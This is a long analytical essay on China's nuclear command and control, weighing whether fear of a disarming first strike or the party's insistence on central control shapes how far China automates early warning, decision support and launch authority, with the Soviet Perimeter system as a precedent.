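# China's nuclear command and control: second-strike fears and the incentives to automate

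## How nuclear command works in China, and what automating it could mean

Nuclear command and control consists of the people, procedures, sensors and communications that a country's leaders use to learn of an attack, decide what to do, and order or forbid the use of nuclear weapons. China tested its first nuclear device in 1964 and has built its command system around retaliating, mainly with land-based missiles, after another country strikes first. In *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*, Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) put the arsenal at about 620 warheads.

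China has computerised much of the system that carries orders to its missiles, and it is adding satellites and radars that could warn its leaders while enemy warheads are still in flight. No public evidence shows that it has given a machine the authority to launch. The dispute is about how much of the other work between the first alarm and a launch China automates, and whether fear of a surprise attack pushes it to automate more.

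### The basic terms

A disarming first strike is an attack meant to destroy an opponent's nuclear forces or leadership before it can retaliate. Chinese leaders have long worried about this kind of attack. During the border conflict of 1969, the Soviet Union made nuclear threats against China. That October Marshal Lin Biao, who was directing military affairs, put the army on alert and dispersed the country's leaders, which made it harder for one strike to kill them all. Cunningham (2019), in *Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications Systems of the People's Republic of China*, describes this as the only time China has alerted its nuclear missile force. The Chinese scholar Wu Riqiang has pointed out that the force's missiles could not have reached a Soviet city at the time.

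A second strike is nuclear retaliation by a country that has already been attacked, and a force is survivable if enough of it would remain to retaliate. If an attack destroys every missile silo but misses a dozen missiles on trucks, the country can still use those dozen for a second strike, provided that somebody with authority is alive to order it and the order gets through. *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* (Saalman, 2026) summarises a 2018 report in which Chen Qi and Zhu Rongsheng of Tsinghua University set out the usual reasoning that nuclear states need a retaliatory force strong enough that no opponent dares to strike first.

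China's declared policy of no first use is a pledge never to be the first to use nuclear weapons "at any time and under any circumstances". Taken literally, the pledge rules out a nuclear response to a conventional air raid, even one on a nuclear missile base. The government repeated it in a white paper of November 2025. Cheng (2025), in *Continuity and Change in China's Nuclear Posture*, finds that China still appears to follow the policy in its doctrine and operations, but adds that leaders could drop it if they faced a threat to their existence. Admiral Charles Richard, then head of US Strategic Command, was more skeptical, saying in 2021 that he could drive a truck through the policy. Whether or not the pledge is sincere, a country that promises not to strike first has to build sensors, bunkers and communications that still work after a nuclear attack.

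The last two terms, negative and positive control, describe what any such system has to guarantee. Negative control is assurance that nobody uses a weapon without a valid order, and positive control is assurance that the weapon is always used when a valid order comes. Keeping warheads in storage, away from their missiles, serves negative control, because a crew without a warhead cannot launch a nuclear strike. Sending an officer by road to a unit whose radios have failed serves positive control. The two goals conflict, since a lock that stops a rogue commander may also stop a loyal one whose superiors are dead. Cunningham finds that Chinese leaders have ranked negative control higher since the 1960s, and that they chose strict control even where it conflicted with the survivability of the missiles.

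### The path of an order

Two bodies head China's nuclear command: the Politburo Standing Committee, the small group of leaders that runs the Chinese Communist Party, and the Central Military Commission, the top military body of party and state. Xi Jinping leads both. According to Cunningham, both must authorise any use of nuclear weapons and any rise in the nuclear force's alert level. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Annual Report to Congress* (2025) describes turbulent changes in the commission's membership since 2022, mainly because of corruption cases.

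Once the leaders have decided, the order probably passes from the commission to its Joint Operations Command Centre in Beijing, then to Rocket Force headquarters, a missile base, a brigade, a battalion, and finally a launch company. The Rocket Force, called the Second Artillery until 2016, is the service that operates land-based missiles. A Chinese missile "base" is a regional headquarters with several brigades under it, garrisoned in different places. Cunningham counted six such bases in 2019.

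The Rocket Force's computerised command system allows skip-echelon command, which means sending an order directly to a lower unit, past the headquarters in between. Headquarters can address a brigade, a battalion or a single launch company, so brigades could still receive orders from Beijing if an enemy had destroyed their missile base. In a 2024 report for the China Aerospace Studies Institute, a US Air Force research centre, Wood, Stone and Corbett go further. Saalman reports that they think a nuclear order would most likely go directly from the commission to the launch units. In their account, Rocket Force headquarters has a smaller role than in Cunningham's.

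Both accounts leave out the theatre commands, the regional joint headquarters that direct the army, navy and air force in wartime. Conventional missile units can take orders from a theatre command because their strikes have to be timed to fit what the ships and aircraft are doing. Nuclear retaliation needs no such coordination. The exclusion goes back at least to 1967, when the commission issued regulations that put the missile force's development, deployment, movements and operations under its own direct control, while the other services answered to regional commands. Bypassing the theatre commands keeps the decision in few hands, as party leaders have always wanted, and makes a launch faster by removing a relay from the chain. It is hard to tell from outside which motive weighs more, and the question matters for later sections because the same arrangement can look like political caution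 or preparation for speed.

The order travels by radio, cable, fibre-optic line and satellite. If all of these fail, liaison officers can deliver it in person, according to a 2004 missile force textbook that Cunningham cites. Missile units also have reserve and rear command posts, which they staff only when the force leaves its peacetime alert level. Submarines do not fit this scheme well because liaison officers cannot reach them at sea. Wu has suggested that this may lead Chinese leaders to consider pre-delegation, meaning advance authority for lower commanders to use nuclear weapons in stated circumstances. Cunningham found no evidence that they have granted it to anyone.

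### Five functions that a state can automate separately

"Automation" is an ambiguous term, especially in Chinese. The missile force's encyclopaedia, which Cunningham quotes, defines "military command automation system" as another name for a system of command, control, communications and intelligence, made up of people, equipment and software on a network. A Chinese article praising progress in command automation may therefore be describing only officers sending each other messages by computer. Splitting the process into five functions helps keep the meanings apart.

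1. Sensing is the collection of signs that an attack is under way. Infrared satellites pick up the heat of a rocket launch, and radars pick up the missile later in its flight. China also began building a network in 1974 to detect nuclear explosions, since a country that means to retaliate must first know that a nuclear weapon has hit it. Automated sensing means that software picks the launch out of the background without waiting for an analyst to notice it.

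2. Assessing is working out what the signs mean: whether the attack is real, who launched it, how large it is and where it is heading. Software can do part of this through sensor fusion, which combines data from several sensors into one assessment.

3. Deciding is the choice whether to retaliate, when, and against what. Decision support is software that sorts information, assesses threats or proposes options while a person decides. Automated retaliation is a system that could launch, or release authority to launch, without a fresh decision by national leaders.

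4. Transmitting is getting the order to the launch unit and proving that it is genuine. Skip-echelon command belongs here.

5. Executing is what the launch unit does with the order. Technology has already removed some of this work. Until a few years before Cunningham wrote, crews could fire China's mobile missiles only from sites that surveyors had measured in advance, and analysts believe that at least two newer types no longer need this.

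A state can automate any one of these and leave the others to people. People most often confuse transmitting an order with deciding to give one. A faster network delivers an order sooner but doesn't change who gives it. It may even give the leaders more control. If Beijing can communicate directly with a launch company and watch the launch preparations by live video, as Cunningham says commanders can, it has less need to trust the officers in between. Automated retaliation would reduce the leaders' control by taking them out of the process at the moment they care about most.

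However, automating the assessment of an attack can also affect the decision to retaliate. If a computer gives a leader a single, high-confidence assessment minutes before impact, the leader still formally decides, but the assessment largely determines the choice. Richter and Tom (2026), in *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*, judge it unlikely that China maintains automated retaliation, but they worry about automated assessment. Once software has merged the data from satellites and radars, officers may find it harder to tell which sensor saw what, and so harder to catch a false alarm. The danger grows if China adopts what the Pentagon calls an early warning counterstrike, a launch after sensors indicate an attack but before the warheads land.

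### What outsiders can know

China publishes principles for its nuclear forces but very little about how it would operate them. The problem extends beyond China. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, describes growing uncertainty about how far states are building artificial intelligence into nuclear command systems. Claims about automation in China rest on six kinds of source, each with a typical weakness.

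Military textbooks, which Chinese officers write for other officers, are the richest source on alert levels, command posts and the chain of command. But they do not necessarily reflect the views of the country's leaders, as Cheng notes, citing the analyst Gregory Kulacki. She reasonably adds that because China restricts talk about nuclear policy, a view's publication may mean that leaders find it tolerable. Age is also a problem, because Cunningham relies on the 2004 textbook for the couriers, the launch company as the bottom tier of command, and the use of skip-echelon orders after the loss of a base. Cheng relies on the same book for the idea that an existential threat might lead China to consider first use.

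State television and the military press show real equipment and units. After the September 2025 parade, Korda (2026), in *The Pentagon's (Slimmed Down) 2025 China Military Power Report*, read the designation DF-31BJ off a missile canister in footage from a state broadcaster, and took the J to stand for *jing*, "well", the army's word for a silo. But the state chooses what is filmed, and the footage doesn't show how an order would reach the missile. Reports of exercises need the same caution, because Chinese media have themselves reported that some units put off drills until they had their best people or ideal weather.

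Most claims about artificial intelligence in China's early warning start with technical journals, which show what Chinese engineers are working on. Richter and Tom, for example, cite a study by Xue Guibin and colleagues, who have links to a missile test complex in Xinjiang and tried to detect ballistic missiles faster and more automatically by combining sensors. Such a study is good evidence of interest but weak evidence of deployment, because armed forces everywhere pay for research that they never field. Richter and Tom concede that nobody can say with high confidence what checks China requires before nuclear use.

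Satellite images are the most solid evidence available, and researchers have used them to find entire missile fields. The Chinese military builds its bases to standard layouts, which makes new ones easier to recognise. However, the images can show a radar or a bunker but not the software inside it or who has to approve the software's output.

US government reports draw on spies, intercepted communications and images, so they can contain information that outsiders could not find. They seldom include evidence, because it could expose the source. The Pentagon's 2025 report said that China had probably loaded more than 100 silos with missiles. Korda's team at the Federation of American Scientists, which monitors the same silos using commercial images, had not found enough evidence to corroborate this by January 2026. The Pentagon may well be right, but Kristensen and colleagues warn of institutional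 bias and worst-case thinking in such statements, and the record gives their warning some support. In 1984 the US Defense Intelligence Agency projected that China might have more than 800 warheads by 1994. In 2020 the Pentagon put the number in the low 200s.

The remaining source is interviews, which can correct a misreading of a text, but only if the person interviewed knows the answer. Semafor's *China's nuclear thinking has shifted* reports the view of Tong Zhao, a specialist on Chinese nuclear policy, that many top Chinese officials and experts don't know the government's nuclear strategy themselves. American officials are not always more reliable. Some have told Kristensen and colleagues that Chinese submarines carry nuclear warheads on patrol, but the team has found no confirmation.

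Checking one kind of source against another works less well than one would hope. Kristensen and colleagues point out that governments and private analysts build on each other's estimates, sometimes without the reader noticing, so three reports that agree may all come from a single claim.

Analysts have drawn three conclusions from this material. Some argue that fear of a disarming first strike, heightened by American advances in sensors and missile defence, pushes China to automate more of the process so that it can still retaliate. Others argue that the party's insistence on controlling every nuclear weapon from the top limits automation, especially where it affects the decision to launch. A third group argues that artificial intelligence could make nuclear decisions safer by giving leaders better information and more time, a view that some Chinese experts support and others sharply criticise.

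## The case that fear of a first strike pushes China to automate

Analysts who expect China to automate more of its nuclear command start from its weaker position relative to the United States. China has about 620 warheads, while the New START treaty let the United States keep 1,550 deployed. In *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) expect on theoretical grounds that nuclear states in general will find risky automation more attractive the more they fear for their ability to retaliate. Applied to China, the argument has four steps, and the last is by far the weakest.

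### From fear to automation

A smaller force has more to fear from a disarming strike, because the attacker has fewer weapons to find and destroy. Chinese military writers discuss this danger openly, and China Brief's *Experts See Risk and Reward to Integrating AI in Nuclear Weapons*, a survey of Chinese writing on the subject, gives several examples. A 2021 op-ed in the *PLA Daily*, the military's newspaper, warned that drone swarms could get through air defences, threaten China's means of retaliation and give the attacker "unilaterally assured destruction". Analysts at the National University of Defense Technology worry about cyberattacks that paralyse nuclear systems before anyone can identify the attacker. Other Chinese experts doubt the drone threat, pointing out that drones with conventional explosives can't break reinforced silos and would struggle to find missile trucks in mountain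 caves, but such fears can shape policy even if they are unfounded.

Leaders who fear that a first strike would destroy their missiles believe they have less time to respond. A government confident that enough of its missiles will survive can let the warheads land, find out what happened, and retaliate hours later. Without that confidence, it has to act while the warheads are in the air, which means within about 30 minutes for a land-based intercontinental missile and about 15 for one fired from a submarine.

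Once there is a deadline, every minute a machine saves is valuable. *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995) includes an interview with General-Colonel Varfolomei Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the Soviet rocket forces. He said that satellites detected a launch about 30 minutes before impact, but the military treated an attack as confirmed only when radar had checked the warheads' path, about 14 minutes before impact. The order to retaliate took 13 seconds to reach every launch site, and the missiles needed 60 seconds to get ready. On those figures, Soviet leaders had nearly 13 minutes to decide. An earlier missile took 20 minutes to prepare and would have left them no time, so in this case faster machines gave people more time to think.

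China Brief similarly concludes that as China builds sensors that could let it launch on warning, it gains a reason to use artificial intelligence to analyze the data. Chinese experts say the volume of information could otherwise overwhelm commanders, and that software could help them tell real warnings from false ones.

Being able to respond quickly doesn't help if the people who must decide are dead. A state that fears this can authorize its officers in advance to use nuclear weapons. Blair (1993) wrote in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* that American commanders had such authority from the 1950s until at least the mid-1980s, which they could use if they lost contact with national leaders and saw signs of nuclear explosions on American soil. The state can instead rely on a machine, which may appeal to leaders who don't trust their officers. Horowitz and colleagues suggest that a regime afraid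 of a coup might automate its nuclear forces so that a few trusted people can keep control of them.

### Perimeter, the Soviet precedent

The Soviet Union built a system for this situation. By the early 1980s, its leaders had reasons to expect an attack on themselves. David Hoffman, a journalist who wrote a history of the late Cold War arms race, told Daily Kos (2009) that President Carter signed a directive in 1980 that made the Soviet leadership a target, and that American officials leaked that part so that Moscow would know. He added that NATO was preparing to station Pershing II missiles in West Germany, which the Kremlin feared could reach Moscow in six to ten minutes. Documents published by the National Security Archive (2018) confirm that senior Soviet officials feared a Western first strike in 1983, to varying degrees.

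Engineers designed the system, called Perimeter and nicknamed the Dead Hand, to guarantee retaliation after a strike had wiped out the leadership. Blair revealed it to the public in 1993, drawing on interviews with Russians who had designed and operated it. In his account it works as follows:

1. In a crisis the General Staff, the highest military body, sends an activation message to a special radio station. The message contains part of the codes that unlock the missiles.
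2. Instruments at the station check whether communications with the General Staff have broken off and whether nuclear explosions have occurred nearby.
3. If both have happened, the station puts together a launch order and transmits it to communications rockets as far as 600 miles away.
4. The rockets launch themselves and fly over the missile fields for about 30 minutes, sending signals that fire the missiles below without any action by local crews.

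The Soviets tested this on 13 November 1984. A communications rocket launched from the Kapustin Yar test site relayed an order to a missile in Kazakhstan, which flew to a target area in Kamchatka. Perimeter went on combat duty the next year, according to an obituary that Hoffman wrote in West Hawaii Today (2012) for Valery Yarynich, an officer who helped perfect it.

Accounts differ on what people still had to do. Blair wrote that a small team carried out "certain mechanical procedures" and that the rest was automatic. In Hoffman's account, the decision to launch fell to three or four duty officers in a buried concrete globe. They had authority to launch if three conditions on a checklist were met: the leadership had switched the system on, all contact with the Kremlin and the commanders had stopped, and there was seismic or other evidence of nuclear strikes. Hoffman says Soviet planners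 also drew up a version without the officers but gave it up as too risky.

Korobushin described a system very like that abandoned version as though it were in service. He said in December 1992 that no one needed to push a button, although the system was off and leaders would activate it only in a crisis. Nine months later the missile specialist Viktor Surikov told Hines and colleagues that he and his staff had designed the automatic trigger, but that Marshal Akhromeev had rejected it on Korobushin's own recommendation and it "was never realized".

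Hoffman's version is the most plausible because he and Surikov agree that Soviet leaders turned down a fully automatic trigger, and because he draws on Yarynich, who worked on the system. Yarynich also gave Blair key details, so Blair's account is not fully independent of Hoffman's. Even with officers in the bunker, Perimeter counts as automated retaliation, because national leaders would not have to decide again.

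The Soviet precedent only partly supports the argument about China. Fear of losing the leadership did lead the Soviet Union to automate. But Soviet leaders, who thought missiles might reach Moscow in six minutes, still kept people in the bunker and left the system off in peacetime.

### A proposal for Washington and a forecast for Beijing

Lowther and McGiffin (2019), in *America Needs a "Dead Hand"*, argued that the United States might need an automated system of its own because hypersonic and stealthy cruise missiles could leave a president six minutes or less, and the existing command system might be too slow for that. They proposed that the president choose responses in advance and that artificial intelligence detect an attack, decide which approved response fitted it, and direct the retaliation. They acknowledged that this went well beyond Perimeter, since the system would act on its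 own assessment of the incoming threat.

Lowther and McGiffin also considered other remedies. The United States could build a force robust enough to absorb a first strike, with missiles on roads and railways. It could plan to strike first if intelligence showed an imminent attack. Or it could place missiles near its adversaries' borders and coasts, giving them equally little time to respond, which might persuade them to agree to arms control. They admitted that artificial intelligence was "no panacea" and said that their main concern was the shrinking time, whichever remedy the country chose. O'Brien (2019), in *Whither Skynet?*, replied within a month that an American Dead Hand should remain "a dead issue".

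If six minutes of warning would justify an automated launch system in the United States, the same reasoning ought to apply to China, which has fewer warheads to lose. American missiles near the Chinese coast would strengthen that reasoning. But Lowther and McGiffin don't predict that China will automate its launch decisions. They say only that Russia and China lack the moral dilemmas that trouble Americans, and they give no evidence for this.

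Gordon Chang, a longtime critic of Beijing, does make the prediction in *In the Age of AI, Will Machines Start a Nuke War?*, published by the Pacific Research Institute. He argues that automation would make it pointless to kill China's leaders, because their deaths would set off a nuclear strike. He quotes Brandon Weichert, an editor at the *National Interest*, who says that China is already "marrying nuclear-tipped missiles to powerful artificial intelligence capabilities". Neither man points to any Chinese doctrine, equipment or test. Chang's main evidence is that China, at talks in Geneva in May 2024, rejected an American proposal to keep artificial intelligence out of launch decisions. He doesn't mention that Xi Jinping and President Biden agreed that November on the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. He also describes Perimeter as fully autonomous, which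 it probably never was. His prediction may be right, but the article gives little reason to believe it.

### Would a machine make the threat more believable?

Another possible reason to automate is to make nuclear threats more credible. A leader who threatens nuclear war may back down because carrying out the threat would be suicidal. A computer doesn't take the consequences into account unless someone has programmed it to.

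Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, tested whether automating nuclear launch makes people take a threat more seriously. In September 2023 they asked 800 British citizens to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030. All of them first read Vladimir Putin's vague warning to NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces there. Half then read that Putin had threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon if NATO did so, and that he would make the final decision. The other half read the same threat, except that an artificial intelligence system would launch automatically and a computer would make the final decision. Both groups read that British and American intelligence had confirmed the order.

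People given the automated threat took it more seriously than those given the human-controlled version. They put the chance that Russia would use nuclear weapons 12.3 percentage points higher, and 20% of them strongly opposed crossing Putin's line, compared with 10.9% of the other group. They also put the chance of a mistaken launch more than 13 points higher.

The results were weaker in harder tests. In February 2024 Schwartz and Horowitz repeated the experiment with about 1,060 people and dropped the sentences about who would make the final decision. Respondents still found the automated threat more credible, but the difference in their willingness to cross the line was no longer statistically significant. In October 2024 they showed both versions to 117 members of the British Parliament. The MPs put the chance of nuclear use at about 39% in either case and saw no significant difference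 in the risk of accidents, but their support for crossing the line was about 9 percentage points lower when a machine would respond. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been less sure of their estimates when a computer was involved, or thought it easier to justify backing down.

These respondents show how the targets of an announced threat might react, but not what Chinese leaders fear or how much risk of an accident they would accept. The scenario also fits China badly. Putin's hypothetical threat is a response to conventional weapons during a war of conquest, where people have good reason to suspect a bluff. China's declared policy allows nuclear use only in retaliation for a nuclear attack. Few people doubt that a country would want to retaliate for such an attack, but Beijing worries about whether it would still be able to.

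### When automated retaliation would pay

A simple comparison of expected losses shows what the argument needs. Let *a* be the yearly chance of a disarming strike without automated retaliation, and *b* the yearly chance with it. Let *L* be the loss from such a strike, *q* the added yearly chance of an accidental launch, and *C* the cost of that accident. Automated retaliation pays only if

(*a* − *b*)*L* > *qC*

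The left side is the expected harm the system prevents by deterring an attack, and the right side is the expected harm it causes. Nobody knows the real values, so the numbers here are illustrative. Suppose that *L* equals *C*, because an accidental launch would probably bring devastating retaliation. If automation cuts the yearly chance of attack from 0.2% to 0.1%, it reduces expected harm when *q* is 0.05%. When *q* is 0.2%, it increases expected harm, because it adds twice as much risk as it removes.

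Fear raises a leader's estimate of *a*. A leader who puts the chance of attack at 1% a year, and thinks automation would halve it, will accept the system even if *q* is 0.2%. This is how Horowitz and colleagues' claim would work in practice. An exaggerated fear can therefore lead a leader to accept a system that adds more risk than it removes.

The size of *q* depends heavily on what triggers the machine. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) describes a false alarm on 3 June 1980, when a faulty 47-cent chip caused a display at Strategic Air Command, which ran the American bomber force, to show two incoming missiles and, eighteen seconds later, 200. Bomber crews started their engines, and the alert lasted more than half an hour even though the operators had sensor data showing no attack. NORAD, the command that ran the warning system, said that equipment faults produced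 false information two or three times a year.

A machine that launched on warning, as Lowther and McGiffin proposed, would have to catch every such fault by itself. Perimeter would not have reacted to this one, because nothing had exploded and the leaders were still in contact. But an order sent after the explosions can't launch missiles that the attack has already destroyed. A system like Perimeter therefore protects a country against the loss of its leaders but does nothing to protect its missiles.

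### Where the argument is weakest

Fear of a first strike gives China a much better reason to speed up its warning system than to let a machine launch weapons. Better sensors and networks save minutes and still leave a person who can refuse to launch, though a wrong assessment may mislead that person. Giving a machine launch authority saves only the minutes the decision takes and allows retaliation if the leaders are killed, but it raises *q*.

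A state that fears a first strike can also invest in things other than automation. In the Chinese writing that China Brief surveyed, the proposed responses to vulnerability include more mobile missiles, missiles better able to penetrate defences, and communications networks with more backup. The survey mentions no Chinese expert who wants to give a machine authority to launch. China Brief concedes that this is weak evidence about Beijing's plans.

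Secrecy is another difficulty, because a system can lower the chance of attack only if the attacker knows about it. If it is secret, *b* equals *a* and the left side of the condition is zero, while the risk of an accident remains. Yarynich told Hoffman that keeping Perimeter secret was "utter stupidity" for this reason. Hoffman guesses that the Soviets kept it secret because they feared the United States would target it. China has not announced such a system, and announcing one now would contradict what Xi agreed with Biden.

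A secret system might still reassure the leaders who have it. A Soviet leader who had switched on Perimeter could leave the decision to the officers in the bunker instead of having to decide within six to ten minutes, based on a warning that might be false. If that prevented a panicked launch, the system's net effect on the risk of accidents could be small or even favourable. Beijing would then have a reason to build such a system secretly, and outsiders could easily miss it. American intelligence tracked both missiles in the 1984 test, but the United States did not learn about Perimeter until after the Soviet Union collapsed.

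## The case that party control keeps automation in check

A secret Chinese version of Perimeter is possible, but it would break with past practice. Since the 1960s, the Communist Party's leaders have arranged their nuclear forces so that nobody below them can start a nuclear war, and they have accepted a more vulnerable arsenal as a result. Giving a machine launch authority would add another way for a weapon to be launched without their order.

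### Control ahead of survival

In 1967, during the Cultural Revolution, new regulations put the missile force directly under the Central Military Commission. Cunningham describes how that decade of political turmoil delayed the command system needed to carry out the regulations. Chinese strategists and missile officers generally agree that the force could not launch nuclear weapons independently of other units until 1984, so the leaders had decided who would control the missiles about 17 years before the force could use them by itself.

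Saunders notes in *PLA Autonomy and the Chinese Military Purges* (2026) that many analyses of Chinese politics assume a tacit bargain in which the party leaves the military some autonomy. Cunningham's evidence suggests that any such bargain has always excluded nuclear weapons.

The clearest sign of party control is where China keeps its warheads. Cunningham wrote in 2019 that China stored them apart from the missiles in peacetime, in a central depot inside a mountain in Shaanxi province. Missile units could receive them only after the Central Military Commission and the Politburo had ordered a higher alert. The depot has the same military rank as a missile base, so a base commander does not outrank the people who hold the warheads.

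The missile force has three alert levels. At the lowest, used in peacetime, warheads and missiles stay apart. At the second, units prepare to carry out a launch order, and at the highest they are ready to do so. Chinese military texts say that warning of an imminent missile attack would put the force on alert to help it survive, but that it would launch after the attack rather than on warning.

China probably also has technical locks, which stop a warhead from working until somebody enters a code. In the 1990s scientists from the Chinese Academy of Engineering Physics, which designs the country's nuclear weapons, asked the United States for help with such devices but received none. Cunningham thinks China developed its own, got help from Russia, or both.

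These locks are central to her finding that leaders put strict control ahead of survivability. Chinese leaders kept the warheads in distant tunnels even though, with locks fitted, this added little protection against a rogue crew and made a disarming strike easier. An attacker could try to hit the depot, or the roads out of it, before the warheads reached their missiles.

Another possible explanation for storing warheads apart from missiles is that China's leaders thought a surprise attack unlikely and expected to have days or weeks of crisis in which to move the warheads. Separation would then have carried little risk, and they might give it up once they felt less safe. This matters for any forecast about automation, because leaders who value control for its own sake will hold on to it as their fear grows, while those who kept it only because the risk seemed low may not.

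Cunningham found no sign that China has authorized officers in advance to launch nuclear weapons, even if an attack kills the leadership. This fits the rest of the record, but it is weaker evidence than the warhead depot, because a government that had given its officers that authority would have good reason to hide it.

### What silos and submarines put in doubt

According to American claims that independent analysts have not confirmed, China has loaded its new silos with missiles meant for launch on warning and sent armed submarines on patrol. If these claims are true, separate storage and the three alert levels no longer apply to part of the force. An intercontinental missile arrives in 30 minutes, which is too little time to move a warhead from a tunnel in Shaanxi to a silo in Xinjiang, so a silo missile can launch on warning only if its warhead is already in place. Its crew would also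 have to be ready at all times, which amounts to the highest alert level in peacetime.

China could load missiles into its silos without warheads and keep the warheads nearby, perhaps at one of the smaller storage sites in each missile base's area. It would then keep more of its old safeguards, but it would have to raise its alert level before an attack to make any use of the warning.

The silos and patrols don't cast the same doubt on the locks or on the absence of pre-delegation. They make both safeguards more important, because a crew with an armed missile needs only the code, or permission to use it, to launch. Outsiders know less about the locks than about the other safeguards.

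Cunningham wrote that a move to launch on warning would depend on whether leaders changed their order of priorities. She expected China to need about another decade to get early warning satellites working, but it has moved faster. Erickson's *World's Fastest Nuclear Force Ramp-Up* (2025) relays the Pentagon's account that China launched two more of these satellites in 2024 and early 2025, and that they can reportedly detect a missile within 90 seconds of launch. By Cunningham's test, Chinese leaders seem to care more about survivability than they did in 2019. However, launching on warning still requires somebody to give the order, and leaders can leave themselves less time to decide without giving up the decision.

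### The submarine that hears nothing

The choice is harder for submarines, because no courier can reach them when the radio fails. Wu Riqiang, whom Cunningham cites, thinks China communicates with its missile submarines through two super-low-frequency radio stations, in northern Shaanxi and Henan. He thinks the same stations serve its attack submarines, so an enemy would have a reason to bomb the stations even in a conventional war.

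Suppose a submarine carrying nuclear missiles is at sea and its captain stops receiving messages. Beijing may have been destroyed, the transmitting stations may have been destroyed while Beijing is untouched, or the submarine's receiver may have failed. Chinese leaders have to decide beforehand what the captain may do in that situation.

If a submarine's missiles stay locked until a code arrives from Beijing, the captain can't start a nuclear war by mistake. But an enemy can then keep the submarine from firing without finding it, by destroying either the leaders or their means of reaching it. If the captain may unlock the missiles after a long enough silence from Beijing, retaliation no longer depends on Beijing's survival, but a conventional raid on two radio stations could lead to nuclear war. Leaving the warheads ashore gives the tightest control, but the submarine then can't carry out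 a second strike unless China has time to arm it.

A computer that unlocked the missiles after a period of silence would not solve this problem, because it would still have to distinguish a destroyed government from a broken transmitter. It would probably do that worse than a submarine captain, who could put up an antenna and listen for civilian radio.

China can reduce the risk that its submarines lose contact with their commanders. Chinese publications suggest that the military is studying other ways to reach them, including extremely-low-frequency radio, aircraft and satellites. The newer JL-3 submarine missile may also help. Erickson gives its range as about 10,000 kilometres, enough to reach much of the continental United States from waters near China. The Pentagon wrote in 2021 that a submarine with the older JL-2 would have to sail north and east of Hawaii to threaten the American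 east coast. With the JL-3, it can stay in the South China Sea or the Bohai Gulf, where Chinese ships and aircraft can protect it. A captain close to home has less need for independent authority than one alone in the mid-Pacific, although couriers still cannot deliver orders to a submarine at sea.

### Other ways to secure retaliation

Party leaders have less need for an automated launch system if they have other ways to make retaliation likely, and China is investing in several. Erickson reports Pentagon estimates that the arsenal roughly tripled between 2020 and 2024 and is on course to pass 1,000 warheads by 2030. Many missiles travel by road. Missile units also train to live and work in underground shelters for long periods, with real weapons and rationed food and water, presumably to practise waiting out a nuclear attack. Their communications troops practise setting up a field command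 network within 30 minutes. The missile force can also add forward command posts to its reserve and rear ones.

These measures weaken the case for automated retaliation by making an attack less attractive. The fearful leader in the earlier comparison accepted a machine that added a 0.2% yearly risk of an accident because it halved a 1% chance of attack. Suppose more missiles and better tunnels have already cut the chance of attack to 0.2%. Halving that removes only 0.1 percentage points, so the same machine adds more risk than it removes. These illustrative numbers show why a leader with other options may never need to give up control.

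This reasoning applies better to missiles than to leaders. Even a thousand warheads would be no use if nobody with the authority to order a launch survived, and a backup command post can only relay orders. China has not published the legal framework for its nuclear command, so outsiders don't know who would inherit Xi's authority if an attack killed him. The Soviet Union built its Perimeter system to deal with this danger, which remains the best reason to think China might want something similar.

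### Chinese warnings against automated retaliation

Some Chinese writers have argued openly against developing automated nuclear retaliation. In July 2021 the *PLA Daily* published an expert's warning against it. The expert cited two false alarms, the American incident of 1980 and one in 1983, when Soviet satellites mistakenly indicated that American missiles were on their way. People recognised both alarms as false.

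Richter and Tom cite this article, along with Xi's 2024 agreement with Biden on human control, as signs that China's leaders see the need to guard against unauthorised use. Their judgement that China is unlikely to maintain automated retaliation is plausible, but the evidence is weak. One article shows only that the military's editors were willing to print the argument, which the commission may not accept, and a public promise is easy to make.

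Richter and Tom also report counterevidence. In November 2025, the director of an office in the Rocket Force's equipment research academy won praise for eliminating security measures that had slowed command and control. These may have been routine network checks that didn't affect who can launch a weapon, but the praise suggests that at least part of the force rewards speed over caution, whatever its leaders prefer. Chinese research on false alarms shows a similar tendency. Richter and Tom found many proposals for better detection software and few for rules that would slow a launch.

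### Purges as a test of the argument

The argument from party control assumes that leaders distrust anyone else who could launch a nuclear weapon. Xi's recent treatment of his generals leaves little doubt that he distrusts them. In *The Purges Within China's Military Are Even Deeper Than You Think*, Lin, Hart and colleagues (2026) count 36 generals and lieutenant generals whom China officially purged between 2022 and February 2026, and another 65 who are missing or may have been purged. The Rocket Force suffered most, losing all four of its past commanders. Lin and colleagues attribute this mainly to corrupt procurement, and partly to the extra scrutiny that comes with controlling nuclear missiles.

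In January 2026 the purge reached Zhang Youxia, the senior vice chairman of the Central Military Commission, and Liu Zhenli, the chief of its Joint Staff Department. The *PLA Daily* said they had "seriously trampled on and undermined" Xi's authority as chairman. Western media carried claims that Zhang Youxia had leaked nuclear secrets to the United States, but *When Loyalty Becomes Liability*, an analysis from the Stockholm research institute ISDP, finds the claims unsubstantiated and a political explanation more plausible.

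China removed Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli from the state commission on 28 August. This left two active members, one of them Xi, on a body that used to have seven (AsiaOne, *China removes 2 top generals from supreme military command body*, 2026). The party expelled the two generals on 21 September (China Military, *Zhang Youxia, Liu Zhenli expelled from CPC, military*, 2026). In late October it promoted the commission's only remaining general, Zhang Shengmin, to the Politburo (ABC News, *China elevates a military general to Politburo, seeks to strengthen party discipline*, 2026).

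Distrust on this scale could lead Xi to tighten human control by having loyal officers watch every step of a launch. It could instead lead him to prefer machines that carry out his orders without any general's cooperation, as Horowitz and colleagues suggested regimes that fear a coup might.

Xi has visibly replaced people with other people. In July 2023 he gave the Rocket Force's top two posts to a navy admiral and an air force general on the same day, which Erickson calls unprecedented. Zhang Shengmin, the general who survived the purges, spent most of his career in the missile force on political work and discipline, and became the military's chief anti-corruption official in 2017. These appointments are consistent with tighter human control, but they haven't always worked. The admiral, Wang Houbin, is one of the four commanders Xi later purged, and repeated failures of this kind could make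 automation more tempting.

Nobody has publicly shown that the purges led China to automate any more of its nuclear forces. China's command network lets headquarters bypass intermediate officers, but the missile force introduced it around 1998, long before the purges, and it transmits orders without making decisions.

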